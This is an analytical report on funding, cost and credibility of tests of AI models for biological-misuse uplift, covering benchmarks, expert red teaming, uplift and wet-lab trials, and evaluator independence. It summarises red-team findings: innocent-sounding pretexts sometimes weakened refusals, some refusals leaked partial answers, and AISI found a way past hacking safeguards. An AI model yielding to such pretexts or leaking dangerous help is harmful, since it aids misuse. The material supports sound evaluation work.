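# Who should pay for tests of AI-enabled biological misuse, and how the payer affects their credibility

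## What is tested, who pays and what counts as independence

AI developers, governments and outside groups test whether AI models could help someone make or use a biological weapon. They most want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Measuring it requires biologists, paid participants, sometimes a laboratory, and often a version of the model that only its developer can supply. The company whose model is being tested often pays for this work.

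In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, spent a week testing two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI paid for the work. The newer version scored above the human experts on all four of SecureBio's sets of biology questions. It usually declined to give practical help with dangerous work, although some of its refusals included part of the answer. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

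How far to trust each finding depends largely on the kind of test behind it, which version of the model the testers had, and which parts of the work the payer could have influenced. It would be hasty to reject this result just because OpenAI paid for it, or to accept it just because virologists produced it.

### Five kinds of test

The cheapest test to repeat is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which testers score each new model, often against human experts. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology. GPT-5.5 got 52.0% of them right, and no expert who took the test did better. Most of the expense comes at the start. For one of its own benchmarks, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 protocols from their own laboratory work, with three questions on each, and then had 12 other PhD-level experts take the test to set a human baseline.

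A benchmark score is evidence of what a model knows, but it doesn't show whether a person with little training would think to ask the right question or could use the answer. Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. Opus 4, an Anthropic model, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's human-pathogen questions after SecureBio corrected for refusals, but Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions, so the comparison rests on the few it answered.

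In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and has to finish a job with several steps, such as writing code for a laboratory robot or working through a protein design. These tasks test whether a model can carry out work and not only describe it, but they cover only the part done on a computer. GPT-5.5 refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it hard to conclude much from the rest.

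In expert red teaming, people play the adversary to find out what harmful help a model can or will give. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the GPT-5.5 versions. Unlike a fixed question set, this let them follow up odd answers, and they found that a harmless-sounding reason for asking sometimes weakened a refusal. But this kind of work has no comparison group. Experts can also recognise a good answer, so their sessions are a poor guide to what a beginner would get out of the same model. Another limit is that red teamers usually try each scenario only once, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

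In an uplift trial, researchers assign some people to work with a model and others to work without it, then compare the results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several such trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with the newest Claude models scored much higher and made far fewer fatal errors. Of the tests discussed so far, this is the first that bears directly on uplift, though it measures only a written plan. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and hands-on skill that protocols leave out.

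Wet-lab studies, in which participants do physical laboratory work, address that last gap and are the most expensive. A small one can easily produce little useful information. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight people and basic protocols and saw no uplift, but the people who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. A larger trial solves only some of these problems, since no responsible study has participants make a real weapon. They do harmless work that resembles the dangerous kind, and researchers still have to infer how the results apply to the dangerous work.

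The five kinds of test depend on one another. AISI's working plan was to start with automated tests that take a few days, and to move on to red teaming and human trials, which can take several weeks, only if the early results were worrying. Human trials, in turn, show how high a benchmark score has to be to cause concern. AISI called it an open question how far the cheap tests can replace the expensive ones. A funder who pays only for benchmarks therefore depends on someone else to pay for establishing how scores relate to real-world help.

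### The parties, and the versions of a model

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and also bring in outsiders. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three uses for outside assessment: confirming a safety claim, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the firm lacks. The outsiders are mostly third-party evaluators, such as SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research. METR and Apollo Research are better known for testing whether models act autonomously or deceive their users.

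The British and American governments have their own institutes, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) respectively. These can base tests on what their governments know about real threats, which private evaluators mostly cannot do. National laboratories have secure facilities and cleared staff, and universities have teaching laboratories and students who might take part in a trial. Philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving and Sentinel Bio, pay for some of the work but don't build models and usually don't test them.

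These categories describe roles, and one organisation can have several kinds of payer at once. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and further grants from an industry forum. It also belongs to a consortium that won a European Commission contract, and will supply biological evaluations under it for three years. Calling SecureBio "developer-funded" or "philanthropically funded" would be accurate for particular projects but misleading about the organisation as a whole.

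The same evaluator can also get quite different results depending on which version of a model it tests. The public version is the easiest for a misuser to get, and outsiders can test it without a special arrangement. But its safeguards are on, so a poor result may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that its safeguards blocked the answer.

Testers who get a pre-release version of a model can report before the developer decides whether to launch it. OpenAI gave outside evaluators secure access to early checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during its development) before it released GPT-5. A checkpoint may differ from the model the public gets. For example, the GPT-5.5 versions that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the one OpenAI launched.

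To learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, testers want a helpful-only model, one without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such a model "railfree" and distinguishes it from one with only its outer filters off. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had the outer filters off but the trained refusals still in place, so refusals spoiled some of its agent tasks. CAISI, testing before the same launch, received a version with reduced refusals. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, SecureBio had both kinds. On one agent task, the railfree version set a new record, while the version meant for launch refused. A tester with only the launch version would have learned about the safeguards but not the model's underlying ability.

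Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run or modify the models. Evaluators can remove a model's refusals and test the modified version without asking permission, but malicious users can also remove the refusals without permission.

### Four meanings of "independent"

In its safety report's summary of the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI called SecureBio "an independent third-party evaluator" without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the test. Whether the phrase was fair depends on which of four meanings one gives it.

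Most people judge an evaluator's independence by who pays it. Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they test. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other engagements, and refuses any funding that depends on the result. Apollo Research asks clients to pay a fair market price but takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. The argument for charging is that the work costs money and that an evaluator with set prices owes nobody a favour. The argument against is that a client who is free to choose its evaluator can take the next contract elsewhere.

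An evaluator's independence also depends on its owners, board, other lines of business and personal ties, which may not be apparent from who pays for a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of Accenture, a consulting firm that will place evaluators inside Anthropic while promoting Anthropic's products to businesses. SecureBio has a milder version of the problem. The OpenAI Foundation, which is closely tied to OpenAI, gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's disease-detection division. According to SecureBio, the evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets, and the grant doesn't limit what anyone there may publish. These barriers are sensible, but both divisions still belong to one organisation, which has an interest in staying on good terms with a large donor. Apollo's rule would forbid a grant like this if one treats the foundation and OpenAI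 as a single organisation.

Independence also depends on analytic autonomy, which is the evaluator's control over the methods, the interpretation of the data and the text. The GPT-5.5 test shows why control of the text matters. In its own report, SecureBio wrote that the model steered dangerous questions towards safer answers in a way "consistent with" earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4. In its summary of the same work, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 had "stronger guardrails" than its predecessor, and left out the finding that some refusals contained part of the answer. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as an earlier draft. SecureBio's one direct measurement of refusals could not show whether the guardrails were stronger, because its figure for GPT-5.4 included the outer filters and its figure for GPT-5.5 did not. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because SecureBio published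 its own report.

The last issue is control of access to the model, which public funding does not guarantee. AISI does not depend on developers for its budget, but it depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-5.5. When it tested the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking, it found a way round them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI was then unable to verify that the final configuration worked.

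Similarly, METR refuses company payment and keeps control of its methods, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing on company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. In SecureBio's GPT-5.5 test, the developer paid and controlled access, while SecureBio wrote and published its own analysis. It would be hard to say which of the two is "more independent".

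### Credibility and correctness

The question of who should pay is about credibility, which here means the weight an informed outsider should give a result. Credibility is different from correctness. A company's staff can run a careless test and correctly announce that a model is safe, while a publicly funded trial with impeccable rules can miss a real effect by chance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator would publish a reassuring report on 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Such a report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 4.5 (90 divided by 20). If worry about losing the next contract makes the evaluator gentler, so that 60% of dangerous models also get a reassuring report, the same report multiplies the odds by only 1.5. It is weaker evidence about the same model because the evaluator is now more likely to publish a reassuring report when the model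 is dangerous.

A developer's payment is a stronger reason to doubt some findings than others. Any pressure from the developer would favour reassuring results, so OpenAI's money was hardly a reason to doubt SecureBio's finding that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes gave away part of the answer. A statement that the safeguards had improved would deserve more suspicion. An organisation that exists to reduce biological risk, with donors who share its concern, can face pressure too, since it may have some incentive to find that the risk is serious.

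The payer is only one of the things that affect a test's credibility. Anthropic's wet-lab pilot had eight participants, so it would have been weak evidence whoever had funded it. The 52% score on the virology test is probably the most reliable number in the GPT-5.5 report, because the test uses a fixed set of questions and leaves fairly little to the evaluator's discretion. But the score falls far short of showing what a person could do in a laboratory, and a different payer would not change that.

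## What the tests cost

Testing an unreleased model for a week probably costs about $50,000, writing a benchmark of 300 expert questions about $420,000, and running a wet-lab trial with 150 people about $1.75 million. These are rough estimates that combine published pay rates with assumptions, because few testers publish what they spend. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, is unusual in giving a total cost, over $200,000. For most tests, a funder has to work from job advertisements, grant pages and descriptions of methods. Some items seem to have no public price, including laboratory rent, ethics approval and information hazard review (a check by biosecurity experts on whether publishing a result could help someone do harm).

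### Expert time

Experts write the questions, check one another's work, take the test to set a human baseline, and grade long answers. Published pay for this work is mostly between $40 and $100 an hour. FutureHouse's *Evals contractor interest*, a recruitment page from an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, offers the equivalent of about $50 to $100 an hour to people with, or studying for, a master's degree or PhD in biology. Experts who wrote and checked questions for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, earned about $100 an hour, according to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, paid biologists $200 for each computer-based task they finished, with a five-hour limit on each. The experts spent 175 hours on the baseline, and their fees came to about $7,000, or about $40 an hour.

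None of these rates is for a virologist who has handled dangerous pathogens and can judge what an attacker would find useful, and no such rate seems to be public. The budgets below assume $150 an hour for such specialists and $100 for other biologists.

WMDP's total cost comes to about $48 per question. At $100 an hour, that pays for less than half an hour of work, including writing the question and having at least two experts from different organisations check it. The experts may have worked quickly or for less than $100 an hour, or the total may leave out some work by people whose employers were already paying them.

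Benchmark developers discard many draft questions. OpenAI collected more than 100 protocols for the test mentioned earlier and kept 52, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). At that rate, a funder who budgets only for the finished questions would run out of money about halfway through the writing.

Tests on dangerous subjects go through further checks. The WMDP team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had two more experts review every biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers checked the whole set against American export controls.

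Skimping on the human baseline can change the result of a test. In *ABC-Bench*, the experts' average scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1, and every model tested beat the median expert. But Liu and colleagues suspected that the experts could have done better. The experts had to write code where a biologist would normally use a design tool, and they got no feedback between tasks. Their pay depended on reasonable effort, not on their scores. If the team had paid for a longer baseline and let the experts use their normal tools, the same models might have looked less impressive.

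Graders are another large expense when participants write plans instead of choosing answers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe an uplift study at Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Separate panels of technical and operational experts graded the plans without knowing which came from people with access to the model. For a biological plan with five stages, each technical grader must give 17 scores and each operational grader 12. If two people from each panel graded every plan, and each took two hours per plan at $150 an hour, grading would cost $1,200 per plan, or $240,000 for a study with 200 plans.

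### Participants, laboratory and staff

The cost of a wet-lab trial depends more on the number of hours than on the hourly rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. The trial held 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week for eight weeks, and its 153 participants attended 37 on average. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol.

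In a more recent advertisement for a *Research Protocol Technician*, for a study that runs from September to November 2026, Active Site offers $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400, the same as for its summer round. Over 156 hours, that comes to $4,325 to $6,495 per person, or about $28 to $42 an hour, including the bonus. Under its previous name, Panoplia Laboratories, the organisation advertised for a *Molecular Biology Technician* at $30 an hour with a $1,000 bonus, though that job may not have been part of an uplift trial. Assuming $30 an hour for everything is therefore reasonable but towards the low end.

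Bonuses for success will probably make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but they also give those in the group without AI a reason to consult a chatbot at home. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that most participants in their written tasks earned an hourly wage with no performance bonus, which left them little reason to cheat. Hong and colleagues banned homework, supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI sites on the network and recorded what people did online. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI tools. Any trial that pays for success needs a budget for this kind of monitoring.

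Recruiting can be slow because the eligibility rules exclude many people who would be interested. In the 2025 trial, participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and they had to be free for half of every working day for two months. Participants in the Amazon study needed at least one college course in a relevant part of biology but could not have a degree in it.

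Laboratory costs depend heavily on how the organisers let participants work. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory, a stock list that included irrelevant reagents, and unlimited attempts at each task. This is realistic, but a participant who keeps failing keeps using materials. The two groups also needed separate rooms. Hong and colleagues thank a property company, a sequencing firm and several equipment and recruitment businesses for contributions to the study. If any of these were free or discounted, another team would pay more for the same trial.

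The trial needs laboratory staff as well as participants. A job advertisement from Active Site describes staff who run pilot experiments to find out how much time and material a task needs, prepare the biological materials and analyse participants' samples. Keeping the trial fair requires more people. Two coordinators carried samples so that the analysts couldn't tell which group each sample came from, an outside statistician did the random assignment, and a three-person committee decided who had attended enough sessions to count.

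A commercial review board gave the trial ethics approval. The trial also had a biosafety committee and a ten-member advisory board. The advisory board commented on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication.

Model use, by contrast, costs little in a trial like this. The heaviest user in the AI group used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers charge for) in eight weeks. If all 77 people in that group had used that many, the bill would have been about $1,600 at an assumed $15 per million tokens. Free model use from a developer therefore saves a wet-lab trial little money, although permission to use an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, can be very valuable.

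### Why reviewers are scarce

The hardest people to hire are those who can judge whether a model's answer or a published sentence would help an attacker. They need recent laboratory experience, some knowledge of how people have tried to misuse biology, and enough familiarity with AI models to tell a bad answer from a badly worded question. A developer or government must also trust them with the material. Amazon's operational graders also had to estimate how likely the security forces would be to stop a plot at each stage.

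A few people worked on several of the published studies. Jasper Götting of SecureBio led the paper on the Virology Capabilities Test, co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' uplift study, sat on the committee that judged attendance in Active Site's wet-lab trial and commented on a draft of *ABC-Bench*. Seth Donoughe, also of SecureBio, co-wrote the first two and *ABC-Bench*, and helped with the wet-lab trial. This overlap probably makes the studies better and is not improper, but a funder who wants a second opinion on one of SecureBio's tests may struggle to find a qualified person who had no part in it.

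Many other employers want the same people's time. Prolific, which supplies human data to AI developers, advertises for biology experts to train and evaluate models from home (*Biology*). FutureHouse wants people for at least five hours a week. Developers hire biosecurity specialists for their own safety teams. Most active virologists also have their own research, which counts for more in a university career than an unpublished review of a company's model.

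Asking reviewers to work for free makes the shortage worse. There seems to be no study of how payment affects biosecurity reviews, but some effects are easy to predict. Volunteers have to fit the review around their jobs, which is difficult when a test lasts only one week. They can also skim, and it is hard for an organiser to complain about work done as a favour.

Unpaid reviewers usually have a salary from somewhere, and the organisations most willing to lend their staff often have an interest in the result. In the 2025 trial, representatives of funders held two of the ten advisory board seats. Paying all ten members $150 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $30,000, or less than 2% of the trial budget below. Saving that money would be hard to justify, since the board also decides whether the results are safe to publish.

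### Three worked budgets

The first budget is for a one-week test like the one SecureBio ran on GPT-5.5. SecureBio's report doesn't include a price. The team ran seven benchmarks, and experts spent 22 hours in conversation with the models. At an assumed $150 an hour, the experts' time would cost $3,300. If preparing the sessions and writing them up took another 44 hours, the total for the experts would be $9,900.

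The remaining figures in this budget are assumptions. Running the benchmarks and reading the transcripts might take 120 hours, and the analysis and report another 100, for $22,000 at $100 an hour. Contracts, security and information hazard review might take 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000. Model use might cost $5,000 if the developer doesn't supply it free. With 20% for overheads, the whole budget is about $51,000.

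This total leaves out the cost of writing the benchmarks. If each of the seven cost $300,000 and SecureBio can use each in 20 tests before models score too high for it to be useful, the benchmarks add $105,000 to the cost of each test. A developer that pays $51,000 for a week of testing would then be covering about a third of the full cost, and whoever paid for the benchmarks would be covering the rest. Twenty tests may be optimistic, since GPT-5.5 already scored above every expert on four of the seven.

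The second budget is for a benchmark of 300 questions, because a shorter test gives a less precise score. OpenAI compared its models with experts on 52 questions, one from each protocol. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 52 questions and about 6 with 300. The budget assumes that half the drafts fail, as happened with OpenAI's protocols. It allows 30 minutes per answer for the human baseline, since the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had 15 to 30 minutes.

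| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 600 drafts, 2 hours each, $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| Quality checks | 2 experts per draft, 30 minutes each, $100 an hour | $60,000 |
| Information hazard review | 2 specialists per kept question, 15 minutes each, $150 an hour | $22,500 |
| Human baseline | 5 experts per kept question, 30 minutes each, $100 an hour | $75,000 |
| Staff | 2 people for 6 months, at a full cost of $120,000 a year each | $120,000 |
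| Legal advice, secure computing and model use | Lump sum | $20,000 |
| Total | | $417,500 |

This is nearly $1,400 per question, compared with WMDP's $48, mainly because it includes far more expert time per question, as well as staff, discarded drafts and a large baseline. A funder with less money could save $45,000 by cutting the baseline to two experts per question, but a comparison with "experts" would then be based on very few people.

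Recent grants are consistent with an estimate of this size. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI and biosecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for up to a year. Adding to an existing benchmark costs much less. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how well experts working as a group would do on the Virology Capabilities Test. Open Philanthropy also gave SecureBio $18,550 for an online dashboard of test results.

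The third budget is for a wet-lab trial the size of Active Site's. Only the number of people and hours come from that trial. If all 153 people attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would work 23,868 hours.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participant pay | 23,868 hours at $30, bonus included | $716,000 |
| Staff | 8 people for 6 months, at a full cost of $120,000 a year each | $480,000 |
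| Materials and sample analysis | $2,000 per participant | $306,000 |
| Laboratory space and equipment | 3 months at $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Ethics and biosafety approval, 10 paid advisers | Lump sum | $50,000 |
| Laptops, phones, monitoring and model use | Lump sum | $50,000 |
| Total | | $1,752,000 |

The figures for staff and materials are the least certain. If both were twice as high, the total would be about $2.5 million. Based on actual attendance, participant pay would be about $680,000, but payroll taxes would probably offset the saving. Even the maximum AI Safety Fund grant wouldn't have covered the participants' wages, so a trial of this size needs several funders or one large one.

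### What a larger trial can show

The number of participants also determines how small an effect a trial can detect. Suppose that 5% of people complete a set of laboratory tasks with the internet alone, and that a funder wants to know whether a model raises this to 10%. Doubling the number of successful novices would be an alarming result. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

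n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, 0.05 and 0.10. Researchers set a to 1.96 if they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. They set b to 0.84 if they want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

The first part is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84. The expression in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09, or 0.1375. Dividing that by 0.05² (0.0025) gives 55. Multiplying 55 by 7.84 gives 431.2, so each group needs 432 people, and the two groups together need 864. If each person worked 156 hours at $30 an hour, they would earn about $4.0 million in total.

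The same steps give the size of trial needed to detect other effects:

| Completion rate without and with the model | People per group | Participant pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 73 | $0.7 million |
| 5% and 15% | 138 | $1.3 million |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | $4.0 million |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,467 | $13.7 million |

Halving the difference that a trial can detect more than triples its cost. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of people needed when successes are rare, because the exact tests that statisticians prefer in that case require a few more. Testing only whether the model helps participants, and not whether it hinders them, changes 1.96 to 1.645 and reduces the 432 people to 340, or about $3.2 million in pay for both groups.

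Active Site made that choice and still ended up with too few people. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, they needed about 75 people per group, and they recruited almost exactly that many. But the tasks proved much harder than the pilots had suggested, and only about 6% of all participants completed them. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

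The planning figures look optimistic in hindsight, and there was some reason to doubt them. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted completion rates of 12% and 27%. With the same statistical test and the same 90% power, those rates would have required about 115 people per group.

A bigger pilot can be a good investment. Putting 20 people through the whole eight weeks with only the internet would cost about $94,000 in pay. Three or four of them would finish if the assumed completion rate of 18.8% were right, but only one would finish at the rate Active Site saw. A pilot that small couldn't establish which rate was right, but a single success would be good reason to make the tasks easier, allow more time or recruit more people before spending the rest of the money.

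More money alone doesn't make a large trial fast enough to keep up with new models. A site that can take 150 people at a time would need six rounds, or almost a year, to test 864 people. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, and the organisers added both. After a year of such additions, it would be hard to say which model the result applied to. Running several sites at once would avoid this, but each would need its own laboratory and staff.

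Choosing a different outcome to measure is often cheaper than recruiting more people. Suppose a model makes success 1.4 times as likely. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 people per group and $21 million in pay, while detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes 91 people per group and about $850,000. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes a similar point about its own trial. Success rates on individual tasks were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect, although success on a single task is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole process. A funder with $1 million may do better to measure single tasks well than the whole process badly, as long as the published report doesn't present the result as evidence about the whole process.

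### Cheaper tests and what they give up

Automated grading removes the cost of human graders after the first run. In *ABC-Bench*, a program checks each answer against fixed criteria, so Liu and colleagues could test eight models ten times on each task without paying anyone to read the answers. But this limits the benchmark to tasks a program can check, which is largely why its tasks are programming exercises. That limit probably lowered the experts' scores.

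An automated score can also differ from the result in a laboratory. When Liu and colleagues ran one model's instructions on a real laboratory robot, all three attempts worked, a better success rate than in the simulator. They think this is because a person in the laboratory passed every error message back to the model, whereas in the simulator the model did not always check its own work. The automated score would have understated this model's ability.

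When the answers are long plans, testers usually have another AI model grade them, though this still takes expert time at the start. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes an example of good practice. Two microbiologists write the grading rules, the team refines them after seeing how the automated grader applies them, and two more microbiologists check the result and throw out questions on which they disagree. If experts graded only 50 of the 200 plans in the earlier example, to check that the automated grader agreed with them, the cost would fall from $240,000 to about $60,000. But an automated grader can be wrong in the same way every time, for example by rewarding long, confident plans. This would favour the group with the AI model, because models tend to write that way.

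Reusing an old benchmark is cheaper still, since the only costs are model use and a little staff time. But benchmarks become less useful over time. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, gives WMDP biology scores for four models, all between 78% and 86%. *The WMDP Benchmark* was most useful for clearing weak models, whose low scores suggested they lacked the knowledge to help with misuse, and few models are now that weak. Its questions have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

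Publishing a benchmark can also make it less useful for human trials. Zhang and colleagues used eight existing benchmarks in their uplift study, which must have saved them from writing many questions of their own. But a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of those early. Private questions avoid this problem, but someone has to pay to write them, store them securely and replace them if they leak.

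Another way to save money is to leave out the laboratory. The longest tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study took up to 13 hours, compared with 156 hours in Active Site's trial. At $30 an hour, that is $390 per person instead of $4,680, so the same budget covers 12 times as many people. At that rate, the 864 people needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would cost about $340,000. But such a study doesn't measure hands-on work, which is the purpose of a wet-lab trial.

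Researchers can also test the same people with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of the 57 people in their study, who alternated between the two. This cancels out differences in ability, so the test needs fewer people. But people may learn from one task to the next, and ten participants are weak evidence for claims about novices in general.

Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second, and they counted the improvement as a form of uplift. But no group revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day. They could have separated the two effects by bringing the internet-only group back to revise its plans too. At $30 an hour, an extra eight-hour day would cost $240 per person. Grading the revised plans, at $1,200 each, would cost more.

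## What other fields show about payers and findings

The missing comparison in the Amazon study would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, so it is hard to blame on Amazon's interest in a reassuring result. Other shortcuts are more ambiguous. A shorter test with fewer attempts saves money but is also less likely to find a problem, and an outsider can't tell which of these the payer wanted. Researchers in medicine, pollution control and finance have studied this problem for decades, and they have far more paid-for findings to compare than anyone has in AI.

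### How a payer can change a result without fraud

A payer's influence starts with the choice of question. A developer could ask an evaluator whether its model gives beginners complete instructions, when the more serious worry is that it helps trained biologists overcome a particular difficulty. The evaluator's answer may be correct and still miss the main risk. Evaluators often have limited say in the choice of question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

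The choice of comparison matters just as much. Suppose that 20% of people finish a task with the internet alone, 35% with last year's model and 40% with the new one. The uplift is 20 percentage points if the control group has only the internet, but 5 points if it can also use last year's model. Either comparison is defensible, since a real attacker could use last year's model too, but the second makes the new model look much safer. An easy task also makes a model look safer, because the control group does well too, as in Anthropic's 2024 pilot.

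Limited effort is probably the simplest way to miss something. Testers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools and further training, and this work has no natural end point. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer on one attempt in ten. A tester who tries once has a 10% chance of seeing it, and one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). If neither sees it, both can truthfully report that they found nothing. A payer who allows only a week for the test makes it more likely that such a report is based on few attempts.

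After a test, someone has to decide which results to report. Researchers compared 274 trial protocols received by a Danish research ethics committee in the 1990s with the trials' later reports. According to the James Lind Library, trials with more significant harms were less likely to report those harms publicly, although the investigators denied holding anything back. In an AI test, an evaluator could report an average score and leave out the one task on which the model beat every expert. A developer can also give a more favorable account of results that the evaluator reported in full, as OpenAI arguably did with SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.5.

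Sometimes nobody publishes the report. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one honest test by luck. A developer that commissions four tests has a 76% chance of getting at least one reassuring report (1 − 0.7⁴, if the errors are unrelated). If it publishes only that one, readers will wrongly conclude from an honest report that the model is safe.

Equally honest evaluators differ in how hard they push a model and in what they count as a dangerous answer. A developer can therefore get a more favorable report by hiring the mildest evaluator, without anyone editing the text. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping around in this way.

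### The next contract

An evaluator that wants more work from a developer has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Suppose the next contract is worth $300,000, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of getting it after a favourable report but a 60% chance after a critical one. The critical report then reduces the evaluator's expected income by (90% − 60%) × $300,000, or $90,000. If the same difference applied to the four annual contracts after that, each of the same value, the total expected loss would be $450,000.

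This is a loss of income, not profit. An evaluator that spends $240,000 on each contract would lose only $18,000 in expected surplus. But a small organisation has usually hired people on the assumption that the work will continue, so the lost income is probably closer to how the loss would feel. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry about this dependence because many evaluators are small. They add that an evaluator's staff may own shares in an AI company or later take a job at one.

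A reputation for severity, however, can also win an evaluator work. A developer that wants to convince a sceptical government gets little from an evaluator that passes everyone, so it has some reason to pay for a strict one. An evaluator that softens a report risks losing this reputation. Suppose that softening a report earns the evaluator the $90,000 above, but that with probability q someone exposes it and the evaluator loses future work worth L. Honesty is then more profitable whenever q × L is greater than $90,000.

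If q is 20%, L only has to exceed $450,000, or one and a half contracts. If q is 2%, L has to exceed $4.5 million, or 15 contracts, and a small evaluator may not have that much future work to lose. Reputation therefore tends to outweigh the payer's influence where outsiders can check the evaluator's work and where clients need a report that will stand up to hostile readers, but usually not where a client only needs to say that somebody tested the model.

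The number of clients also matters. An evaluator with 50 clients can annoy one without much trouble, and may even attract others by doing so. Only a handful of developers build the most capable models, so a biosecurity evaluator that loses one as a client might lose a quarter of its income. But even a large firm can put the client first. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

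### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence on funder bias concerns drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 40 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 51 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Only four papers had usable data on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship affected those findings.

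Standard checks of a study's methods would not have revealed the problem. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias probably came in during the write-up. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said in a release from the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such biases.

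One weakness of these comparisons is that companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

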